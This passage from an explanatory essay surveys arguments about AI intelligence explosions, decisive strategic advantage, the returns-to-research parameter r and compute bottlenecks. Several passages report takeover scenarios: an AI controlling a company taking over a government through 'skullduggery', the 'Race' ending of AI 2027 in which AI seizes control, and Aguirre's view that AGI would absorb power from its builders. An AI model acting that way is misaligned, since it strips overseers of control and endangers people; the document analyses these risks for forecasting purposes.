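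Hanson added that the advantage of going first had shrunk with each great transition in history. Everyone alive descends from at most a few thousand early humans. When farming spread, invading farmers supplied only 20 to 50 percent of the later population in the places Hanson looked at, because the locals learned to farm. Starting the Industrial Revolution multiplied Western Europe's share of the world's descendants by less than 2.5, although it gained more in income, and Britain gained little relative to its neighbours. Hanson attributed the trend partly to better copying and partly to trade, which makes it harder for partners who need each other to displace each other. Yudkowsky thought such trends were a poor guide to an event with no precedent. If simulated minds ran a thousand times faster than people, a country that had them one day early would gain nearly three years of research.

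Hanson also took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would go from insignificance to world domination in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that the argument would still work if this took two years. Hanson replied that the world might then notice after one year and have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". They ended the debate without agreeing.

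Later events have supported Hanson on content and sharing. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of text, and several companies use similar methods and stay within months of one another. Yudkowsky's reply about Engelbart has also held up well, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, a far larger part of the work than Engelbart's tools ever did. But an AI company still buys its chips and electricity from others and learns from research done elsewhere.

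### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead without an explosion

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued that even gradual progress, meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, could end in a decisive lead. Kokotajlo reasoned that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have conquered them. At the faster pace, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that size. No country ever got 30 years ahead because spies and emigrants had decades to spread the secrets of an entire economy, whereas one company would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

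Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. When two identical cars accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a leading project can get further ahead of its rival in ideas without getting further ahead in time.

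The leader's advantage, measured in time, might even shrink. Suppose only 10 percent of its new ideas come from inside the project, and the other 90 percent are public. The public ideas speed up both the leader and its rival equally. The gap in progress between them still grows slightly, but the rival trails by less and less time. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

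The correction greatly weakens the argument that a small project could gain a decisive lead, but not the argument for a very large one. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead far enough to win a war easily. Kokotajlo answered that a company, or an AI that had taken control of one, might be able to take over the US government through lobbying and some "skullduggery" instead of fighting it.

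The 30-year rule is based only on an impression of history. The United States was at least 30 years ahead of the Taliban in most military technology but withdrew from Afghanistan without defeating them.

### What a six-month lead becomes

Suppose developer B is six months behind developer A when A automates its research. A's pace doubles for three months, then doubles again for the next three. A makes 6 + 12 = 18 months of progress, measured at the old pace, while B makes six. B is still six months behind in calendar time, but the gap in progress has grown from 6 months to 6 + 18 − 6 = 18.

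At that moment B reaches the level where A automated its research. If B does the same and speeds up in the same way, while A continues at four times the old pace, the next six months look like this:

| Months after A automates | A's progress | B's progress | Gap in progress | B's delay on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 | 6 months |
| 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 6 months |
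| 9 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 6 months |
| 12 | 42 | 18 | 24 | 6 months |

Progress is measured in months at the old pace, starting from A's initial level. The gap levels off at 24 months of progress because A's pace levels off. If A kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing, but B would still reach each level six months after A.

METR's time horizons for software tasks give a rough idea of what these gaps mean. At the rate the horizons rose between early 2024 and early 2026, the tasks a model can complete become nearly four times longer in six months and about fifty times longer in 18 months. B's AI would be much worse than A's, at least at software.

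This difference may still be temporary. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. A large gap gives A six months to do something B cannot undo, such as disabling B's weapons or destroying the computers B needs to catch up. If no such act is possible, or A won't risk it, B gets the same capabilities six months later. People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether A could and would act, which depends more on weapons and politics than on AI research.

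### Aschenbrenner and "AI 2027"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In the same chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warns that China is still in the race. He expects automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, and then to do the same for weapons. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war as one-sided as the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with far better technology defeated Iraq's large army in a ground war of 100 hours.

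In this version the leader is a country, which largely answers Christiano's objection about size. Aschenbrenner also accepts that the lead depends on secrecy. Much of *Situational Awareness* argues that American AI companies protect their secrets so badly that China could easily steal them. A government would therefore have to work to secure the widening lead, because self-improvement alone would not be enough.

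"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI to build the next one faster. China steals one of its models in early 2027 but stays behind, partly because it has fewer chips. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes a passage in which defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwar. The scenario has two endings. In "Slowdown", developers make the AI safe and the outcome is very good for people. In "Race", the AI takes control and humanity dies out.

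In "Race", neither country keeps the advantage, although the scenario is often cited as a warning that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. Both governments hurry because each fears the other's lead, and the AI ends up with the power. A scenario can show that its steps are consistent with each other but not that they are likely, and the same is true of the group's later forecasts about timing. The group's members do not treat the race as inevitable. In a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed their later roadmap, "AI 2040", in which the United States and China become highly transparent about AI research to avoid racing.

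Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, rejects this kind of argument entirely. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at about zero, partly because computers do not care about anything. That is a weak reason to dismiss a decisive lead, since a machine can help somebody win a war without caring about it. His stronger point is that AI can improve observation and automate weapons, but commanders must still judge what they are fighting for and which risks are worth taking. A country could have much better AI than its enemy and still make these judgements badly.

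AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) states the assumption behind the modern versions of the argument. If AI removes the main bottlenecks in AI research, a single factor, how good a country's best AI is at AI research, drives all of that country's strategically important capabilities. This comes close to assuming the fourth step, that the leader can turn better AI into power. Even so, lasting dominance by a superpower is only one of the three possible outcomes the paper gives for the race. The others are a war started by the losing side and the loss of control over AI.

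### What fails if the loop is slow, and what can fail anyway

If self-improvement is slow, the argument fails at an early step. If automation made research 50 percent faster and the pace then leveled off, a six-month lead would grow to only nine months of progress at the old pace. Rivals would have time to copy or steal what they lack, and they would catch up before the leader could turn its lead into factories or weapons. The leader could still win in other ways, such as through the economic feedback in Sytsma's model, but self-improvement would not be the main reason.

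A fast loop supports only the second step of the argument, faster progress. The leader might still have a close rival. If a rival automated its research two weeks later and both then worked at four times the old pace, the gap would be only eight weeks of progress at the old pace. Theft could close even a very wide gap, because a stolen model contains the results of all the research behind it, though the thief would still need enough chips to run it.

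Turning the lead into power could also take too long. A superintelligent AI might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it in large numbers and test it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, two guests argued that a country can't test a disarming nuclear strike on the real target, so launching one would be a terrible gamble even with a capability that was 95 percent effective. A faster self-improvement loop would help with designing such an attack, but it wouldn't make that test possible.

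Rivals may also try to stop the leader. Both AI Scenarios and Aguirre expect major powers to act if they believe an enemy is about to gain a decisive advantage, and they could sabotage its data centres. The leader would then need to finish before anyone noticed, so Hanson's objection to the two-year foom applies here too.

Finally, the AI may not obey its owner. Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built it. The leading developer could then succeed at every technical step and still gain nothing from its lead. Faster self-improvement makes this more likely, because people have less time to check each generation of AI before it designs the next.

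## When automated research would keep speeding up

Once AI does all of a company's AI research, progress keeps accelerating only if the gain in AI researchers makes up for the growing difficulty of discoveries. Whether it does can be worked out with a short equation, and depends mainly on the returns to research, a number called *r*.

### The condition for acceleration

The equation describes how fast AI software improves:

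growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given stock of chips can do. Its growth rate is the proportion by which it rises each month.
- *R* is research input, which one can think of as the number of researchers, human or AI.
- λ (lambda) describes how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
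- β (beta) describes how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time *A* doubles.
- *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *R* with *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β).

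The ratio *r* is λ divided by β. If *r* is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls.

The same ratio applies to human research, so researchers can estimate it before full automation. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows *r* times as fast, so each doubling of cumulative effort brings *r* doublings of efficiency.

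The table below uses a λ of 1 and an assumed time of one month for the first doubling after full automation. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 1, 1.35, 1.81, 2.44 | 46 times higher |
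| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4,096 times higher |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 1, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 | Infinite after about nine months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | Infinite after about three and a half months |

The work gets harder in every row, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion.

Feedback loops with *r* above 1 have existed before. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of world population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, while the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people had more ideas about how to grow food, and the extra food supported more people. Growth has since slowed, largely because people chose to have smaller families, which nobody could have predicted from the loop alone.

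### Why the process ends before infinity

At *r* = 1.2, the intervals 1, 0.89, 0.79 and so on add up to about nine months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. The equation has stopped describing anything real by then, because a fixed stock of chips can carry out only a limited number of operations per second and any useful task takes at least some operations. Efficiency therefore has a ceiling. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this point. At the ceiling, *r* would be zero because further research would not help, so *r* must fall below 1 at some point before efficiency gets there.

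The time needed to make each improvement also limits the acceleration. After 30 doublings at *r* = 1.2, software would be a billion times as efficient as it was at the start, and its projected efficiency would become infinite about nine days later. The next doubling would have to take less than a day, and in that time the AI researchers would have to find an improvement, test it and build it into the systems doing the research.

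*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents this as a general result. Growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the "generation time", the time from one AI to the better one it builds, rapidly approaches zero. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose each generation takes a month, and the first improves efficiency twofold, the second fourfold, the third eightfold and so on. Efficiency would always be finite, but after six months it would be about two million times higher. An intelligence explosion could therefore be very large even if growth never reaches infinity.

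Eth and Davidson expect generation times to shrink somewhat, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If new algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. They conclude that long training runs would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it.

They also doubt that the ceiling is just above the first AI able to do all AI research. Humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and there is no reason to think evolution stopped at the most intelligent mind possible. The first such AI will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests room for better methods. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't establish how much.

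### Estimating *r* from past research

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Their simplest example covers algorithms of all kinds. For problems with large amounts of data, the median type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson warn against relying on this figure, since most programmers do not invent algorithms.

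The estimate they trust most comes from Epoch AI's work on image recognition between 2012 and 2022, when training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field to represent effort, and its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

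Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Image recognition data leave out techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, which multiply the gains from better training. The data also measure how little computation a system needs for an old task, and so miss most of the value of being able to do a new one. Correcting each omission might double *r*, which brings their estimate to between 1 and 4. But researchers made all of this progress while their supply of chips was growing quickly. A software explosion would happen without that growth, and computation for experiments might run short. To allow for this, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

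At the bottom of this range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.71 times as long. The data are therefore consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle. The adjustments are also mostly judgement, and each is big enough to move *r* across 1. The estimates do show that software research has not had diminishing returns severe enough to make an explosion implausible from the start.

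### How fast and how far an explosion could go

Knowing that *r* starts above 1 is not enough to tell how far progress would get before *r* fell. In August 2025, Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden tried to estimate this as well. They ran many simulations of the period after full automation, holding the stock of chips fixed and drawing three uncertain quantities from a range each time: the initial speed-up, *r*, and the distance to the ceiling. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. Their "years of progress" are measured at the recent pace, which includes the contribution of extra chips.

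These probabilities depend heavily on the ranges. For *r*, Davidson and colleagues report a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If equal proportional steps within that range are equally likely, *r* starts above 1 in about 58 percent of cases. On the initial speed-up, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers considered a sudden abundance of AI labour. Their guesses suggest that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. They also expected limited computation for experiments to hold progress back.

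The distance to the ceiling is the weakest of the three assumptions. Davidson asked various people how much more efficient software could become than a human brain, and estimated a total improvement of 6 to 16 factors of ten, or about 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Whenever the simulation draws a ceiling less than ten years away, it can't produce ten years of progress in one year, however high *r* is. Davidson has called the limits especially speculative and accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would make very large explosions more likely.

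The 60 percent figure is therefore a careful summary of two researchers' beliefs, and it is much less like a measurement than the 1.4 for image recognition. It also includes cases in which progress never accelerates after the initial jump.

### A large speed-up without runaway growth

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that automating AI research would greatly speed up progress even if *r* were below 1. Davidson agrees in *Speed-up calculator* and gives two reasons. The first is that AI researchers would increase in number faster than human ones. A company can hire only so many more people each year, but the supply of chips grows quickly, and more chips can run more AI researchers and train better ones.

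The second reason is the feedback loop, which adds to progress even when it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and new chips lead to one doubling of software efficiency. That doubling lets more AI researchers run, and their work produces another half a doubling. The researchers added by that half produce a quarter, and so on, for a total of two doublings instead of one. In general, the loop multiplies the pace by 1 / (1 − *r*), which is 2 at *r* = 0.5, about 3.3 at *r* = 0.7 and 10 at *r* = 0.9.

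Using his best guesses for all the inputs, Davidson calculates that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast. If software and chips each account for half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. He assumes that the supply of chips keeps growing, so the faster pace would last as long as that growth continued.

Greenblatt's own figure is larger. At *r* = 0.7, he calculates, the first year after full automation would bring about 3.5 years of progress. The equation at the start of this section can test this. With λ = 1, *r* = 0.7 and a fixed stock of chips, it gives efficiency after *t* years as

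(1 + 3*gt*/7)^(7/3)

where *g* is the yearly growth rate at the moment of full automation. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months. At that pace, 3.5 years of software progress is seven doublings, or a 128-fold improvement. The formula gives 128 after one year if *g* is about 16, which is roughly 12 times the current rate. The calculation therefore works if full automation immediately makes software progress 12 times as fast, a speed-up that many of those who expect full automation would find plausible.

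The result is much harder to reach if a "year of progress" includes the contribution of extra chips. If software supplies half of all progress, 3.5 years of progress would then require 14 doublings of software, and full automation would have to make software progress about 100 times as fast at the start. The initial speed-up also has to account for earlier automation, because AI will already be doing much of the research shortly before it does all of it, and will have made some of the easy discoveries. Greenblatt therefore starts with a smaller speed-up, which reduces the result to about 2.5 years.

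This scenario differs from an explosion in the second year, when the formula gives just over two more doublings from the same 12-fold start, close to today's pace. If *r* were 1.2, progress would keep getting faster until it neared the ceiling. An outside observer would struggle to tell the two apart during the first few months, because both begin with a sudden jump. With an initial doubling time of one month, the third doubling takes 0.79 months at *r* = 1.2 and 1.81 months at *r* = 0.7, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect that difference.

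### When AI does only part of the research

The calculations so far have assumed that AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what happens before that point. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it in such different ways. Instead, they ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in the number of people, chips or other outside inputs, and they call this a "self-sustaining acceleration".

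Their main tool is the elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 percent. They measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. They begin with a model in which people do the research, and the only loop is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Progress accelerates if 1 percent more knowledge makes discoveries come more than 1 percent faster. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the speedup is well below 1 percent, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

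The second model adds AI that helps with research. After some rearrangement, progress accelerates if

*r* × *a* × *b* > 1

where *a* is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and *b* is the elasticity of AI capability to software efficiency. In the simpler equation, twice the efficiency meant twice the research, so *a* × *b* was 1 and only *r* mattered. While people still do essential parts of the work, *a* is lower, and progress may not accelerate even if *r* is 1.5. On the other hand, if one brilliant AI researcher is worth more than many ordinary ones, *a* × *b* could exceed 1, and progress could accelerate with *r* somewhat below 1.

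Cunningham and colleagues then add complications, most of which make an acceleration shorter or narrower:

- If AI improves but people, data or chips remain scarce, *a* or *b* may fall. An acceleration that has begun can then stop.
- AI may get better at AI research without getting better at most other work, so research could run away inside a company while the economy barely noticed.
- AI may be able to improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model. If training spends half its computation on a step that AI can improve and half on one that it can't, then even a perfect solution to the first step only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the second step too.
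- More efficient ways of running AI let the same chips run more AI researchers, which creates an additional loop. This loop could push the total above the threshold when the main one falls short.

Some evidence suggests that the last loop is weak at present. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from paying people to do the same work. Extra copies of an AI add little once they have all found the same easy improvements.

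### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues also give rough numbers for their condition. They take *r* to be 1, because both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a one-point gain requires about 17 percent more effective compute. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must add about as much research as was needed to gain it. They put this threshold at a 15 percent increase in research productivity per point.

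They then compare this with what AI companies report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

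The real figure may be even lower, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their work is just one part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

However, an average over more than a year hides any change within it, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the benefit would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Their calculation is therefore fair evidence that the loop did not sustain itself for most of that period, but poor evidence about the end of the period, the part that matters for a forecast. Cotra's judgement in November that Anthropic's progress had already doubled in speed would fit either a strengthening loop or a one-off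 speed-up.

The paper's second way of estimating *a* puts the threshold further away. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share that goes on running AI researchers reflects how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a number for the value of better AI relative to more AI. Estimates of that number from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would still have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers before the loop sustained itself. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes the share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

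Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They called the effect of AI capability on the rate of new discoveries the most uncertain link in the loop.

### Wider loops through money and chips

Real companies would not hold their stock of chips fixed. A more capable AI earns more, and its developer can spend the money on chips and data to make a still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their most elaborate model. It can operate through the whole economy or through one company's revenue, and they think the company version is clearly under way. In principle, the loop could sustain an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. They left it out of their calculation partly because it is slower than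 a software loop.

AI could also improve the chips themselves. Davidson and colleagues treat chip design and chip production as separate loops, each with its own *r*. For chip technology, they start from the historical record, in which each doubling of research spending brought about five doublings in the computation that a dollar could buy. They make four adjustments:

1. People's thinking accounts for perhaps 60 percent of what goes into the research, which lowers *r* to about 3.
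2. Better chips can both run more AI researchers and train better ones, which doubles *r* to about 6.
3. Discoveries in chip technology are getting harder, which lowers it to about 4.
4. Experts think that present methods are approaching physical limits, which lowers it further by an amount they do not specify.

They conclude that *r* for chip technology is still comfortably above 1. For chip production, *r* is at least about 1 if robots can build chip factories and more robots, because twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots pushes *r* higher. Scarce raw materials could push it lower, but in the past new technology has more than made up for shortages.

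When several loops run together, their values of *r* add up. If software had an *r* of 0.7 and chip design an *r* of 0.5, neither loop could accelerate alone, but together they would reach 1.2. Davidson and colleagues give these rough probabilities that progress would accelerate, provided that regulation and other human choices do not slow it:

| Loop | Alone | Together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|
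| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

The combined figures rise only modestly because the loops share some weaknesses. For example, all three loops are weak if more intelligence does little for research.

*r* determines whether each doubling is faster than the last, but not how long the first one takes, so the 90 percent is not the chance of a sudden explosion. New software can spread through a data centre in hours, whereas a new chip has to be designed, tested and manufactured, and a chip factory takes years to build. An acceleration that begins with a doubling time of two years leaves far more time to react than one that begins with a doubling time of a month. An acceleration that relies on new chips and factories would also involve many more companies, since a typical AI developer depends on others to design chips, make them and build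 the machines that make them. This kind of acceleration is the most probable, and also the least likely to happen secretly inside a single company.

### What data would narrow the range

AI companies already hold much of the information that would settle whether *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could publish without giving away their methods. To calculate *r* from past data, researchers need to know how fast software efficiency and research effort have each grown. Outsiders lack good figures on how much computation went into training models since 2024, which they need to measure efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold improvement in efficiency each year, but the estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold, for the main training run of small models, to tenfold, for all methods together.

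The choice of estimate can reverse their main result. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort threefold, *r* is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls from 15 percent per index point to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculated for Anthropic. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year in the period the higher estimate describes, because companies have rapidly increased their use of AI researchers. Checking this would require records over time of each company's research spending on staff, computation for experiments and computation for running AI.

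Past growth cannot show what *r* would be on a fixed stock of chips, because the stock has never been fixed. The most direct test would be for a company to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computation and measure each team's progress. This would be expensive, though AI could supply the extra labour. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

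The other missing number is how much research a better model adds. In surveys, engineers estimate how much faster they work with AI than without it, but the loop depends on the difference between one model and the next. A company could measure this by randomly assigning teams to the new model or the old one for a few weeks. It would have to repeat the trial with each new model to see whether the benefit was growing. A rise from 9 to 12 to 15 percent per point would be a warning that research was about to accelerate.

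## What could hold automated research back

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. Somebody has to try each idea on real chips, wait for models to train and decide which results matter. If AI multiplies one of these inputs while the others stay the same, each further increase helps less than the one before. Economists call such inputs complements, and they are the main reason progress might slow down even if estimates of *r*, the returns to research, are above 1.

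### When only one input grows

Suppose a researcher spends half of her time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing problems and interpreting results, and every project needs both in the same proportion. A project takes ten days. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, a project takes about 5.6 days, so she completes 1.8 times as many. Even if coding becomes instantaneous, a project still takes five days, so faster coding can at most double her output.

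Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because people can usually replace some of one input with another. A researcher who gets code for free might run a quick test instead of spending a day thinking through an idea. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of it relative to the other. It is zero for left and right shoes and very high for butter and margarine.

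For research that uses labour *L* and experiments *E*, both set to 1 today and given equal weight, the usual formula is

research effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research effort approaches a ceiling that only more experiments can raise. The table shows how much effort rises when experiments stay at 1.

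| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | None |

### Counting computation as an input

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill worked through the case where σ is 1 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They first estimated *r* in the usual way, using the number of published papers to represent research effort. The central estimates for three fields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

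These estimates treat research effort as a single quantity. But full automation on a fixed stock of chips would multiply the researchers without adding chips for their experiments. When σ is 1, each input has a fixed share in the result, which in a competitive market equals its share of spending. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computation in 2024, so computation's share was 59 percent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity, gives about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill chose two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. Doubling labour then raises research effort by only 26 percent, and *r* falls to a third of its original value. This lowers the central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6.

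With the averages of the same estimates and no bottleneck, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If a bottleneck shrinks labour's contribution to a third, each doubling would instead take about 46 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, the next two would take 6.6 and 9.6 months.

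Eth and Davidson had already halved their range for *r* to allow for the same problem, so the dispute is partly about whether to divide by two or by three. An explosion is still possible after dividing by three, because the uncertainty range for language models extends to 3.2, and a third of that is just above 1. Dividing by three also depends on σ being exactly 1, which Ho and Whitfill chose as a baseline and did not measure.

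### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which determines what an explosion requires. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits its ceiling, and an explosion requires discoveries to get easier as software improves. But if discoveries did get easier, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

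They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so they could estimate how much the companies increased computation per employee in response. Their first estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that companies substitute computation for labour easily. Their second estimate replaced raw computation with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and came out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other, such as left and right shoes.

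The estimates disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation. If computation is measured in calculations, which were getting cheaper, this suggests that companies were replacing labour with it. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than salaries. If computation is measured in those experiments, the growing share suggests that companies couldn't easily replace them with labour.

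Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the result, because the method relies on changes, but an error this large makes it hard to trust that the ratio held steady for a decade. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the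 findings inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu both worked on that paper.

### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies to the bottleneck argument. Sceptics often borrow a value of σ from other industries, such as American manufacturing, where it is about 0.7. That value would cap AI software progress at roughly six times its present speed. Davidson objects that the studies behind these estimates cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone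 at their company were as good as its best employee.

Davidson mainly argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both research effort and the number of experiments then grow during an intelligence explosion. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that their number does not grow because developers use the same efficiency gains to make the largest models better. Davidson replies that researchers might predict the behaviour of large models from ever smaller ones. He also points out that over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

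AI could also waste less computation by designing experiments better and stopping unpromising ones early. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. Reducing waste would let a fixed supply of chips support more useful experiments, but only until few wasted experiments remained.

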